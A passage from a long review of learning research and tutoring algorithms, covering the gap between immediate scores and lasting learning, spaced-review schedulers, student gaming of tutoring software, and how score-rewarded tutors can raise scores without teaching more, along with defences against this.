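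Beginners appeared to get most of the benefit, gaining 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained 0.008. The difference between the groups was not quite significant (*p* = 0.066). The trial also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching style between guided discovery, structured repetition and acting like a fellow student, but exam scores did not differ significantly between the styles.

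### Six to nine months of schooling

The paper converts its result, 0.15 standard deviations, into "six to nine months" of additional schooling using a World Bank framework that expresses learning gains as years of schooling. Students in high-performing systems, such as those of the United States and Finland, gain about 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. Dividing 0.15 by these figures gives half to three quarters of a year.

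This range is too narrow, even considering statistical uncertainty alone. The 95% interval for the adjusted effect runs from about 0.02 to 0.28 standard deviations, which converts to a range of under one month to about 17 months. The comparison is also doubtful. The yearly figures describe progress in broad skills that schools teach over many years, while the Taipei exam covered one course in a new subject. A standard deviation on such an exam depends on how much the students in the sample differ, and here it was about 23 points out of 100. An advantage of under four points on this exam doesn't show how far ahead the students would be in a different subject or on a broader test. Angel Chung, the doctoral student who led the work, told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

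The paper, which the team posted online in March 2026, had not yet been peer reviewed, according to the Hechinger Report. The students had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, and many had highly educated parents and some programming experience. A policy that works by getting students to practise longer may do less for students who don't want to practise.

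## Immediate test scores and lasting learning

The Taipei exam came at the end of a long course, but most of the rewards described so far are measured within minutes. Two ways of teaching can rank in the opposite order when scores are taken that early rather than a week later.

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews several decades of experiments showing that performance and learning can each change without the other. In their review, performance is what a person can do during practice or just after it, and learning is the relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer.

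The older finding is that learning can occur without a change in performance. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats ran through a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end of the maze until day 11, and until then they made about as many errors as rats that never got food. Once the food appeared, their errors fell to the level of rats that had found food from the start, because they had been learning the maze during the first ten days.

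Practising after reaching a perfect score can also improve later recall, even though it can't raise the immediate score. Krueger (1929) had one group study a list of words until they could recall all of it, and had another group continue for as many trials again. The second group recalled more on tests up to 28 days later. An algorithm rewarded for progress, like ZPDES, gets no reward for such trials, and a tutor that moves on at 95% estimated mastery never sets them. Moving on may still be sensible, because the extra trials doubled the study time, and a student could instead spend that time on a review some days later.

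### When the better method depends on the test date

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) compared rereading a text with trying to recall it. In their first experiment, 120 undergraduates each learned two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. They read one passage for two seven-minute periods. They read the other for seven minutes, then spent seven minutes writing down everything they could remember, with no feedback. A third of the students took the final test after five minutes, a third after two days and a third after a week. The score was the share of a passage's 30 ideas that a student recalled.

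| Final test | Passage read twice | Passage read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| After 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| After 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Students who reread the material scored half a standard deviation higher on the early test than students who practiced recalling it, but more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on both later tests. Psychologists call the advantage of recall practice the testing effect. Seeing the material again doesn't explain the effect, because the students who reread saw all of it twice, while the others recalled only about 70% of it on their practice test.

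In the second experiment, 180 students each studied one passage. This time, after the learning session, they also rated how well they thought they would remember the passage in a week.

| | Read in four periods | Read in three, recalled in one | Read in one, recalled in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times they read the passage | 14.2 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Predicted memory (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Recall after 5 minutes | 83% | 78% | 71% |
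| Recall after 1 week | 40% | 56% | 61% |

The difference between one and three rounds of recall (56% and 61%) could be due to chance, but both groups did far better after a week than the students who had only read. In the Harvard physics experiment, students gave the worse class higher ratings but scored higher on the immediate test after the better one. Here, the students' predictions and the five-minute test both favoured the method that left students with the least after a week, so a designer who compared the two would have seen no sign of a problem.

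The recall group had already practised the final test's task, writing down a passage from memory. But any advantage from familiarity with the task should have been largest after five minutes, when the recall group was behind.

The reversal can be even larger in mathematics practice. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 2007 experiment in which Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught college students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. One group did blocked practice, with four problems on one solid, then four on the next, while the other group did the same problems in mixed order. During practice, the blocked group got 89% right and the mixed group 60%. On a test a week later, the blocked group scored 20% and the mixed group 63%.

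A student who has just solved three wedge problems knows that the fourth will need the wedge formula too, so blocked practice doesn't require the student to choose a method. Mixing different kinds of problem does, but it also spreads out the problems of each kind, and spacing alone could explain its benefit. In Taylor and Rohrer (2010), *The Effect of Interleaving Practice*, children practised four kinds of problem with the spacing held fixed. Mixing still lowered their practice scores and doubled their scores on a test one day later. The errors suggested that children who had mixed practice were better at matching each problem with the right procedure.

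The effect also holds in ordinary classrooms. In *Interleaved Practice Improves Mathematics Learning*, Rohrer, Dedrick and Stershic (2014) gave 126 seventh-graders the same problems in blocked or mixed order. Students who had mixed practice scored 0.42 standard deviations higher when tested one day after a final review and 0.79 higher when tested after 30 days. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues (2020) gave 54 classes, with 787 students in total, blocked or mixed assignments for four months, and then gave all of them a mixed review. On an unannounced test a month later, the mixed classes scored 61% and the blocked classes 38%. An algorithm rewarded for the next-day test in the 2014 study would have chosen mixed practice but underestimated its 30-day benefit by about half. One rewarded for correct answers during practice would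 probably have chosen blocked problems.

Two teaching methods can also tie on an early test and differ on a later one. *Effects of Massed and Distributed Practice on the Learning and Retention of Second-Language Vocabulary* (Bloom and Shuell, 1981) compared high-school students of French who studied the same words either for 30 minutes in one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. Their scores were almost identical on a test right after the last study period, but four days later the students who had spread out their study scored 35% higher. Hundreds of experiments have found this spacing effect. The immediate score here fails the condition that a proxy must capture the whole effect of a policy, because no formula using that score alone could have predicted the later difference. If time were also penalized, as in the Amazon course, an algorithm would have chosen whichever schedule finished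 sooner, which here was the single day.

How soon a test can show which kind of practice produces more lasting learning depends on the task. Shea and Morgan (1979) taught people three patterns of arm movement in blocked or random order. The blocked group moved faster throughout training, but the random group was ahead overall on a test ten minutes later and still ahead after ten days. With Roediger and Karpicke's passages, the order reversed sometime between five minutes and two days. Harder practice isn't always better in the end, so a designer can't assume that lower practice scores mean more learning. When adults learned to conjugate Spanish verbs in two past tenses, a single session of mixed practice gave no advantage on a test two days later.

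### What an optimizer learns from an early test

A simple model of forgetting makes the effect on a learning algorithm easy to calculate. Suppose that a student's chance of recalling a fact *t* days after study is

$$p(t) = p_0 \times 2^{-t/h},$$

where *p*₀ is the chance right after study and *h* is the half-life, the number of days in which the chance halves. Cramming gives *p*₀ = 95% and a half-life of one day. Spaced study gives *p*₀ = 80% and a half-life of seven days.

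| Day of the test | Cramming | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 40% |
| 30 | 0% | 4% |

The curves for cramming and spacing cross after about seven hours. With the same students, algorithm and facts, a reward based on a day 0 test therefore selects cramming, while a reward based on a test on any later day selects spacing. An equal average of the day 0 and day 7 scores favors spacing, 60% to 48%, but the reward favors cramming if the day 0 score makes up more than about 72% of it.

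More data doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose a bandit chooses between rereading and recall practice, and each student answers one question five minutes later. Suppose also that the success rates are 81% for rereading and 75% for recall practice, as in Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment. After 1,000 students with each method, the probability that rereading has the higher success rate is above 99.9%. Thompson sampling would then give recall practice to fewer than one new student in a thousand. The algorithm has correctly identified the method with the higher five-minute success rate, but it has nearly stopped collecting data on the method that is better for lasting learning.

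Moving the test to day 30 isn't enough either if the tutor keeps teaching until then. The best policy in the toy model would include a cramming session on the morning of the test, which brings recall back to 95% for a few hours. The reward has to come from a test given after a gap in which the tutor can't teach, or on a date the tutor can't predict. If the test falls at a random time in the week after study, average recall is 19% for cramming and 58% for spacing.

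Forgetting slows over time more than the formula predicts. Recall of the reread passage had a half-life of 3.4 days between the five-minute and two-day tests, and about 14 days between two days and a week. For the passage that students had practised recalling, the half-life was 14 days in the first interval and 18 in the second. A tutor that estimated a single half-life from the first two days would predict that students who had reread the passage would remember about a fifth of it after a week, but they remembered 42%. To plan reviews, a tutor therefore needs a better model of forgetting than one constant rate.

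### Atkinson's vocabulary experiment

Richard Atkinson built forgetting into a teaching policy before most of this research existed. Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, assumed that each German word is in one of three states for a given student. The student may know it permanently, know it temporarily or not know it at all. A student translates a word correctly in both of the known states. When the tutor shows a word and then its translation, the word can move between states with these probabilities:

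| State before the trial | Permanent after | Temporary after | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary | *x* | 1 − *x* | 0 |
| Unknown | *y* | *z* | 1 − *y* − *z* |

Forgetting happens while the student is working on other words. Each time the student gets some other word wrong, a temporarily known word becomes unknown with probability *f*. Atkinson assumed that only permanently known words would survive the week before the final test, so the policy aims to have as many words as possible in that state when the session ends. On each trial it picks the word with the greatest chance of entering the permanent state:

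$$\Pr(\text{temporary}) \times x + \Pr(\text{unknown}) \times y$$

The tutor can't observe the states, but it can partly infer them from the timing of correct answers. Suppose that after one study trial a word is permanent with probability 0.3 and temporary with probability 0.7, and that *f* is 0.05. If the student then makes two errors on other words and translates this one correctly, the probability that it is permanent is only 32%. If the student makes 30 errors on other words first, a temporary memory would probably have been forgotten, so a correct answer raises the probability to 67%. A scheduler that counts only correct answers would treat the two cases alike. For this model, the tutor needs to record only the order of right and wrong answers to each word and the number of errors on other words in between.

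Atkinson tested the policy on 120 Stanford undergraduates who knew no German. In a session of about two hours, each student had 336 trials on 84 nouns, an average of four per word. One group of 30 got the words in random order, and another chose their own after being advised to study words they didn't know. The computer used the model to choose words for the other two groups. One version of the model assumed that all the words were equally hard, and the other used separate values for each word, with 420 parameters that Atkinson had estimated from a pilot study.

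| Who chose the words | Correct a week later | Words out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 38% | 32 |
| Computer, all words equally hard | 54% | 45 |
| The student | 58% | 49 |
| Computer, difficulty of each word | 79% | 66 |

During the session the order was exactly the reverse. Students with random words gave the most correct answers, and students under the best policy gave the fewest. A tutor rewarded for correct answers in practice would have settled on the random order, which taught less than half as many words as the best policy. The reason differs from the one in the reading experiment: the better policies kept selecting words that the student had not yet mastered, so their students were practicing harder words. Atkinson did not test the whole list at the end of the session, and the better groups may well have been ahead by then.

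The model's advantage came from the information about individual words. Without it, students did slightly worse when the computer chose the words than when they chose for themselves. The policy looked only one trial ahead because the computers of the time could not evaluate every possible sequence, but earlier simulations had suggested that looking further ahead would help little. Atkinson also listed what the model leaves out, including motivation and links between words, and it treats all students as alike. For a tutor that has to plan over months, the main limit is that the model has only two kinds of memory, so a word that will last two weeks and a word that will last ten years both count as permanent.

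### Schedulers that track forgetting

Later systems replace the three states with a recall probability that declines over time. Robert Lindsey and colleagues developed one such model, DASH, and in 2014 reported on its use in a middle-school foreign-language course that lasted a semester. Kubotani, Fukuhara and Morishima (2021), in *RLTutor*, set out a later extension of it, which for an item that tests a single skill has the form

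$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha - \delta + \beta + \sum_w \theta_w \ln(1 + c_w) + \phi_w \ln(1 + n_w)\Big).$$

Here *α* is the student's ability, *δ* the difficulty of the item and *β* the student's proficiency in the skill. The function *σ* turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The sum runs over time windows, such as the last day, week and month. For each window, *n* is the number of times the student has practised the skill and *c* the number of correct answers. Four correct answers this morning count in all three windows, but in ten days they will count only in the last month, which changes the predicted probability. The logarithm makes each further answer in the same window count for less.

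In the school trial, software used the predictions to decide what each student should review, and the alternatives took the same amount of study time. On a cumulative exam after the end of the semester, personalized review improved retention by 16.5% over the usual practice of studying one chapter at a time, and by 10% over a spaced schedule that was the same for everyone. So spacing alone accounted for part of the gain, as the older experiments would suggest, and the model of the individual student added the rest. Because the exam came after the course had ended, the software couldn't raise scores just by having students practice right before the test.

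Behzad Tabibian and colleagues derived a review schedule mathematically in 2019, with an algorithm called MEMORIZE. Each item has a forgetting rate that goes down when the student recalls it and up when the student fails. The designer sets a cost for each review, and the algorithm minimizes the sum of the forgetting and the reviewing. The solution is short. At every moment, the rate at which the tutor should schedule a review is

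$$u(t) = \frac{1 - m(t)}{\sqrt{q}},$$

where *m*(*t*) is the current probability of recall and *q* the cost of reviews. An item that the student would recall half the time comes up for review at five times the rate of an item with a 90% chance. Tabibian and colleagues checked the schedule against logs from the language app Duolingo and found that learners whose reviews had happened to follow it closely forgot more slowly than others. Nobody had assigned the learners to schedules, so their habits may have differed in other ways.

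Two years later, Utkarsh Upadhyay and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a related algorithm with about 50,700 people who were using an app to prepare for the German driving-theory exam. People whose questions the algorithm selected remembered the material about 67% longer than the comparison groups and were about 50% more likely to return to the app within four to seven days. The 67% figure describes how fast recall faded between reviews in the app, not scores on the driving exam. The algorithm's reward was an estimate of memory over time, so it could be trained without waiting for exam results.

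The most widely used successor is probably FSRS, an open-source scheduler that the flashcard program Anki added in 2023. In the version that followed shortly after, the chance of recall *t* days after a review is

$$R(t) = \left(1 + \frac{19}{81} \cdot \frac{t}{S}\right)^{-1/2},$$

where *S* is the number of days until recall falls to 90%. For a card with *S* = 1, recall is 62% after a week and 35% after 30 days. A formula with a constant half-life that also passes through 90% on the first day would predict 4% after 30 days. A version from 2025 fits the exponent to each user's own reviews. The user still has to choose the target, and the choice matters: accepting 80% recall in place of 90% makes the intervals between reviews about 2.4 times as long.

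All these schedulers optimize a prediction of memory, so their quality depends on the model that makes it. Kubotani and colleagues show how hard it can be to gain more from reinforcement learning once such a model exists. Because training on real students would take too many interactions, they fitted the extended DASH model to a large educational dataset and trained a policy on the simulated student. The reward was the average logarithm of the recall probability over all items, so one nearly forgotten item lowers it sharply. Two items at 50% give a reward of −0.69, while one at 90% and one at 10% give −1.20, although the expected number of correct answers is the same.

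They then taught 30 items to another simulated student over 15 days, with two ten-item sessions a day. The trained policy kept recall higher than random review or the Leitner system, a 1970s method that shows flashcards less often when the student gets them right. But the lead was small and shrank as the sessions went on, and the Leitner system did about as well as random review. Kubotani and colleagues point out that 300 presentations of 30 items may be enough to learn everything under any schedule. The discount on future rewards could also have contributed. At 0.85 per item, a reward one session later counts for only about a fifth of an immediate one, a strange choice for a system meant to preserve memory over days. The experiment had no human learners, so it shows only that the policy suits the simulated student's forgetting curve.

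### A simulated tutor without forgetting

In *PedagoReLearn*, Hallmark (2026) deliberately left out forgetting to see what a learning algorithm would do without it. The simulated student had a mastery level from 0 to 3 for each concept, which never went down. At each step the tutor could teach, quiz or review. The tutor lost 1 point per step, gained 1 for a correct quiz answer, lost 0.2 for a wrong one, and gained 500 when the student fully mastered all concepts.

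The trained tutor needed about 25 or 26 steps to bring the student to mastery, depending on how much detail it had about the student's state, while a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing needed 37. It chose quizzes in 36.1% to 38.6% of steps and reviews in about 30%. Hallmark calls this policy "quiz-dominant" and attributes it to the immediate point for correct answers and the lack of any forgetting that would make reviews worthwhile.

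The argument about reviews is sound, since nothing learned in this environment can be lost and reviews therefore have nothing to protect. The numbers support it only weakly. An even split would have put a third of the steps into quizzes, so the tutor gave only about one extra quiz per session. Even at the start of a session, reaching the 500-point bonus one step sooner was also worth more, after discounting, than the point for a correct answer, so the tutor had more to gain from speed than from easy quiz points. Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. A session that reaches mastery in 25 steps should earn more than 470 points, but the average total was about 125, and the tutor that acted at random took exactly as many steps as the fixed cycle, with no variation between runs.

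Treating quizzing as the symptom of short-sightedness is also odd, because recall practice helped Roediger and Karpicke's students a week later. Whether a quiz serves long-term memory or a short-term score depends on when it comes and whether the student already has the answer at hand, and the simulation modelled neither factor.

### Help during practice and scores without it

Practice scores can mislead even when the test follows immediately, if students have help during practice but not on the test. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment on this in mathematics lessons with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each lesson, the teacher went over a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam on it without any aids. During practice, one group had only their textbook and notes, another could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and a third could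 use a version of GPT-4 with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer and with information from teachers about each problem and its common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with teachers' hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

An algorithm rewarded for practice scores would have ranked the ordinary chat well above the textbook, but the students who used the chat did worst as a group on the exam they took on their own a few minutes later. The hint version produced by far the largest gain in practice but no detectable gain on the exam.

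Forgetting can't explain much of this, because the exam came in the same lesson. A score can mislead because students later forget the material or because they had help, and a tutor's scores can have both problems. The rereading students in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment knew the passage well when tested after five minutes but forgot it afterwards, while many of the students with the ordinary chat had probably never learned the method. A test a week later would reveal either problem. A test the same day without the chatbot would reveal only the second, but it takes little effort and gives results almost immediately.

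The students who had used the ordinary chat didn't realize that they had learned less and done worse on the exam than the others. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the chatbot as a crutch, often simply asking it for the answer.

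## Raising the score without teaching more

The Turkish students who asked the chatbot for answers had high practice scores because the score counted the chatbot's work as theirs. Taking the help away before the test solves only part of the problem. An algorithm that chooses hints, exercises and the length of a course also influences which test questions students will recognize, how fast they work and who stays long enough to take the test. If any of these effects raises the average score, the algorithm will come to favour it just as it would favour good teaching, because both improve the measure it is optimized for. Assessment gaming means raising a score without improving what the test should measure. A tutoring system can do this without anyone planning it, and students do it too.

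### From teaching action to reward

The most direct way to raise a test score is to teach the test's own questions. Suppose a test has 20 questions, chosen from 200 problems that students should be able to solve by the end of a course. Exercise A is nearly a copy of one test question. It raises a student's chance on that question from 40% to 100% and helps with nothing else, so it adds 0.6 points to the expected score. Exercise B explains a method that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points on a fifth of all the problems. Four of those problems are on the test, so B adds 0.4 points. A bandit algorithm rewarded with the test score will settle on A, even though A adds only 0.6 correct answers across the 200 problems and B adds 4. This happens even if the algorithm has no access to the test, as long as it has a record showing that students who did A scored higher.

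Teaching test technique can have the same effect. A student who can't solve 12 four-option questions will get about 3 right by guessing. If a tutor teaches the student to rule out two implausible options on each, the expected number rises to 6 without the student learning any more about the subject.

An algorithm rewarded for correct answers in practice will choose easy exercises, which is why ZPDES rewards progress instead. Another correction is to subtract the question's usual success rate from the score for each answer. A correct answer then scores 0.1 on a question that 90% of students get right and 0.6 on one that 40% get right, while a wrong answer scores −0.9 or −0.4. An average student's expected score is zero on either question, so choosing easy questions no longer raises the reward. But this correction requires a reliable success rate for every question, which new questions don't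 have.

Rewards for speed have a similar weakness. Beck, Woolf and Beal (2000) designed *ADVISOR* to make tutoring systems cheaper to build by having software learn how to teach, instead of having people write the rules. Its policy minimized the time per problem and made students faster. Students solve problems faster when they know more, but also when they get easier problems or hints closer to the answer.

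Suppose a hint that nearly gives the answer away cuts a student's time on the current problem from 60 seconds to 20. An explanation that takes 30 seconds to read and shortens every later problem by 5 seconds needs six more problems to make up the time spent reading it, so a policy that looks only a few problems ahead will never choose it. A drop in solution time is good evidence of learning only if the problems stay equally hard and the students solve them without hints.

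An average can also rise because students leave. Suppose that in a class of ten, five weak students would each gain 5 points and five strong students 20, for an average of 12.5. If four of the weak students quit before the post-test, the average gain of the remaining six is 17.5. An algorithm could cause this by opening the course with exercises that discourage beginners, and its policy would look successful in a log of only the students who finished. Bassen and colleagues suspected something like this in the self-directed course of their Amazon trial, which lost more learners than the algorithm's course.

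Finally, a learning gain rises if the pre-test score falls. If the student who went from 40 to 70 had scored 25 on the pre-test, the normalized gain would be 0.6 instead of 0.5. The score might be that low because the pre-test used terms nobody had introduced, or because it didn't count and the student hurried. This can make an ordinary course look effective when there is no comparison group. It usually can't distort what the algorithm learns, because students take the pre-test before the tutor's first action.

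When a course has several units, each with its own pre-test and post-test, a useful lesson can lower the total measured gain. Suppose a lesson in the first unit adds 5 points to that unit's post-test and, because it also covers some of the next topic, 10 points to the second unit's pre-test. If students score 80 on the second post-test either way, the lesson lowers the sum of the two gains by 5 points. An algorithm rewarded with that sum would drop the lesson, even though students who had it knew more for most of the course.

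### Tests close to the teaching and tests far from it

How much this matters depends partly on how closely the test follows the lessons. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) combined 50 controlled evaluations that compared tutoring systems with conventional classes. In the median evaluation, students who used the systems scored 0.66 standard deviations higher, but the advantage varied greatly with the kind of test.

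| Test used in the evaluation | Evaluations | Average advantage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Locally developed | 38 | 0.73 |
| Both kinds | 3 | 0.45 |
| Standardized (commercial, district or state) | 9 | 0.13 |

The same gap appears in the 15 evaluations of Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used system, where the median advantage was 0.86 on local tests and 0.16 on standardized ones. Reviewers had disagreed sharply about Cognitive Tutor because the early reviews, which reported large benefits, relied entirely on local tests, while the later ones, which reported little or no benefit, relied entirely on standardized tests.

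The table alone doesn't prove that the tests caused the difference. Most of the evaluations with standardized tests were large studies of one algebra program in American schools, while many of the evaluations with local tests were small studies of college students learning other subjects. A few studies avoid this problem by using both kinds of test. In a 1997 evaluation of an early version of Cognitive Tutor in Pittsburgh high schools, the advantage was 0.99 on local problem-solving tests and 0.36 on standardized ones. A later evaluation with seventh-graders found 0.71 and 0.18, respectively. The software and the schools were the same in each comparison, so the gap must come from the tests.

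Copied test questions can't explain the 0.73, because Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose tests reused items from the teaching materials. But a local test can still match a tutor's choice of topics, notation and type of problem. In six further reports, the comparison students read texts made from the tutor's own material or watched recordings of other students' sessions, and the tutor's median advantage was only 0.24. Kulik and Fletcher set these reports aside because they don't compare the tutor with ordinary teaching. They are, however, a better test of whether the tutor's hints and questions teach anything, and they suggest that a good part of the advantage over ordinary classes comes from the material students see.

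Many researchers nevertheless prefer local tests, and their case is strong. The Pittsburgh program taught students to solve realistic multi-step problems, which the multiple-choice standardized test didn't stress. Kulik and Fletcher conclude that the software improved the skills it was designed to teach without harming the skills on the standardized test. A loosely matched test can hide much of what students learn. If a course raises students' success on one kind of problem from 50% to 80%, the average score rises by 6 points on a 20-question test made up entirely of such problems, but by only 0.6 on a broad 20-question test with two of them. If scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 4 points, those gains are 1.5 and 0.15 standard deviations.

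An algorithm also needs data from far fewer students to learn from a matched test. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting an advantage of 0.73 standard deviations takes about 30 students per group, and detecting 0.13 takes about 930. However, coaching raises scores on a matched test as readily as learning does. In the toy example, Exercise A produced the larger rise on the test it copied, and the score didn't show that the rise came from one memorized problem. New problems on the same skills would distinguish the two exercises, because a student who has learned a method can apply it to them.

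Who writes the test also matters. A local test, unlike a standardized one, may be written by people with a stake in the tutor. But the strongest results in the review came from tests that were close to the teaching and written by third parties. The Digital Tutor, which the American defence research agency DARPA funded, trained Navy recruits to run information systems. In one evaluation, students from a 16-week course with the tutor outscored students from a 35-week classroom course by 3.18 standard deviations. The assessment included a four-hour written test, an oral examination before a review board and team troubleshooting of real requests for help. The evaluation involved only 24 students, and Fletcher was one of the evaluators, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, a test based on the job that students are training for is hard to pass through coaching alone.

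### Students who game the tutor

For about as long as schools have had teaching software, students have found ways to get through it without learning. Baker, in *Gaming the System*, traces the first report to 1973, when pupils worked on exercises over a teletype. One high-school student called it "sleazing". It is now usually called "gaming the system" and takes two main forms. In systematic guessing, a student enters 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or clicks every checkbox in turn, until the software accepts an answer. In hint abuse, a student clicks through the hints too fast to read them, because the last one gives the exact answer.

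Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a two-period unit on drawing scatterplots. An observer watched each student about eight times, for 20 seconds at a time, while pretending to look at someone else. Students chatted about other things 11% of the time and gamed the tutor only 3% of the time. Chatting had no significant correlation with post-test scores (−0.19). But gaming correlated with lower scores (−0.38), about as strongly as prior knowledge correlated with higher ones, and the correlation was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for pre-test scores and general academic achievement.

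| Students | Number | Pre-test | Post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often seen gaming | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, pre-test 17% or lower | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never seen gaming, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, since both groups started with almost no knowledge of scatterplots. The students who gamed ended 24 points behind, but there were only eight of them, so the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). The measure of gaming was also crude, since being seen gaming once in eight glances (12.5%) put a student above the 10% cutoff between occasional and frequent gamers.

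Gaming may also be partly a symptom of difficulties that the pre-test missed. Students who often talked with the teacher or a classmate about the subject also had lower post-test scores, even after the same adjustments. This is probably because struggling students asked for more help, not because discussing scatterplots made them worse at the subject. Some of the link between gaming and low scores could arise in the same way.

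Gaming is common. *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) reports that between 10% and 40% of students game at least some of the time, depending on the system. *Help abuse*, a page from LearnLab, a Pittsburgh centre for research on learning, describes a geometry unit in which students misused hints on 36% of their actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one action. Vanacore and colleagues (2024) cite studies in which students who gamed more did worse on state tests and were less likely to enrol in college. These outcomes were measured outside the tutoring software, but again the studies don't show that gaming caused them.

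Software can look for gaming in its logs, for example by flagging several wrong answers or hint requests in quick succession. Some detectors use rules researchers wrote by hand, and others learn from examples labelled by human observers. Both kinds are hard to reuse. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, point out that each new group of students may invent its own strategies, and that the same behaviour can look quite different in the logs of lessons with different interfaces.

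Undetected gaming corrupts the data that a tutor learns from. A correct answer copied from the last hint looks like knowledge, so the software may move the student on too early. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats such answers as a form of data poisoning, a computer security term for corrupting a model's training data. The damage is worse if the tutor also optimizes its hints. Suppose half of the students read the hints and half only click through to the end. A hint that ends by stating the answer will have a high success rate with both groups, so a bandit algorithm rewarded for a correct next attempt will show it more often, which makes gaming easier for everyone.

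Making gaming harder led students to find new strategies, according to LearnLab's *Baker - Closing the Loop*. *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2006) instead tested a tutor that detected gaming and gave students extra exercises on the material they had skipped, while an animated character showed displeasure. Students gamed less, by about half according to a Global Learning Council summary also called *Gaming the System*. Those who received many extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming students usually do. The exercises may have caused this gain, but the students who got many of them were not a random group. The method was also hard to extend to many lessons, and it had been tested only in units of about a week, so the effect could fade as students get used to the character.

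Reprimands alone do little to stop gaming. Baker reports that students told to stop usually started again as soon as the teacher walked away. In *Modeling and Understanding Students' Off-Task Behavior*, Baker (2007) warns that responding to off-task behaviour might reduce it but increase gaming. That would have been a bad trade in the 2004 classrooms, where chatting was associated with much smaller losses in learning than gaming was.

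Improving the lessons may work better than policing the students. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* describes an analysis of a year of data from 22 algebra lessons, in which lesson design explained more of the variation in gaming than student characteristics did. Students gamed more in lessons that were abstract, ambiguous or unclearly presented. Baker's group had compared the lessons on 79 features, and it then redesigned a tutor to remove the ones linked to gaming. With this approach, the software doesn't need to detect gaming.

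### Defences and what they cost

One defence against teaching the tested items is to draw new ones for each student. If every student in the earlier example got a random 20 of the 200 problems, Exercise A would add only 0.06 points on average and Exercise B would still add 0.4. But someone has to write the 200 problems, and some selections will be harder than others.

The 2004 study of gaming used a simpler version. The researchers wrote two nearly equivalent exercises and used each as the pre-test for half of the students and the post-test for the other half. Any difference in difficulty then cancels out in the group average, but it adds noise to each student's gain. If gains have a standard deviation of 15 points and one exercise is 5 points harder, the variance rises from 225 to 250, and an algorithm needs data from about 11% more students to learn as much. That is a small increase for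 a design that blocks the simplest form of coaching.

Transfer tests are a stronger check because their problems differ from the ones students practised, but effects on them are usually smaller and so harder to detect. Designers also have to decide how different the problems should be, since a test too close to the practice rewards memorizing and one too far from it mostly measures what students already knew. Kulik and Fletcher recommend using local and standardized tests together. Designers could train the tutor on the close test, where the signal is strong, and check each new policy on the distant one. If only the close score rises, the cause could be coaching or a distant test that covers too little of the course, so the designers also need some new problems on the same skills.

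Testing students without help keeps a tutor from earning credit for its own answers, which language models tend to supply. Exams like the one in Taipei take up teaching time and need supervision, and some students won't try if the result doesn't count towards a grade. An unaided score is also the wrong target for a skill that people will always use with a tool. For example, a technician who will always have a reference manual may need to learn to search it more than to memorize it.

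Designers can also hide some test items from the algorithm, so that only the people who evaluate the policy see the scores on them. Suppose a policy raises scores by 6 points on the 20 questions used for the reward and by 2 points on 20 hidden questions of the same kind. Most of the gain is then probably specific to the rewarded questions. The cost is a shorter test for each purpose. If a 40-question test has a reliability of 0.85, meaning that scores on two equivalent versions would correlate at 0.85, the standard formula for a test half as long gives

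$$\frac{0.85}{2 - 0.85} \approx 0.74.$$

Hidden items also become less useful as designers reuse them. If designers try ten policies and keep the one with the best hidden score, that score has become part of the reward, and the policy may have won by luck or because it happened to match the hidden questions. A test is less likely to favour the wording of a lesson if its author hasn't seen the slides, as in the Harvard physics experiment, but an algorithm that sees the scores can still learn which lessons happen to match the test.

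The simplest rule is to count students who leave as having a gain of zero. In the class of ten, the policy that drives away four weak students then has an average gain of 10.5 points, compared with 12.5 for the policy that keeps everyone. The rule also lowers the tutor's score when students leave because they fall ill or change schools, which adds noise.

Designers can make the penalty for quitting even larger, as Ruan and colleagues did by setting it at eight points. With a penalty that large, a harder exercise that adds half a point to the test score but raises the chance of quitting by 7 percentage points is no longer worth giving, because the expected penalty is 0.56 points. The algorithm would keep children from quitting by withholding the exercise that teaches more. Researchers could instead ask everyone who quit to take the post-test. This avoids an arbitrary penalty but requires tracking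 those students down, and the ones who agree are probably more motivated than the rest.

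## Language-model tutors rewarded by simulated students' tests

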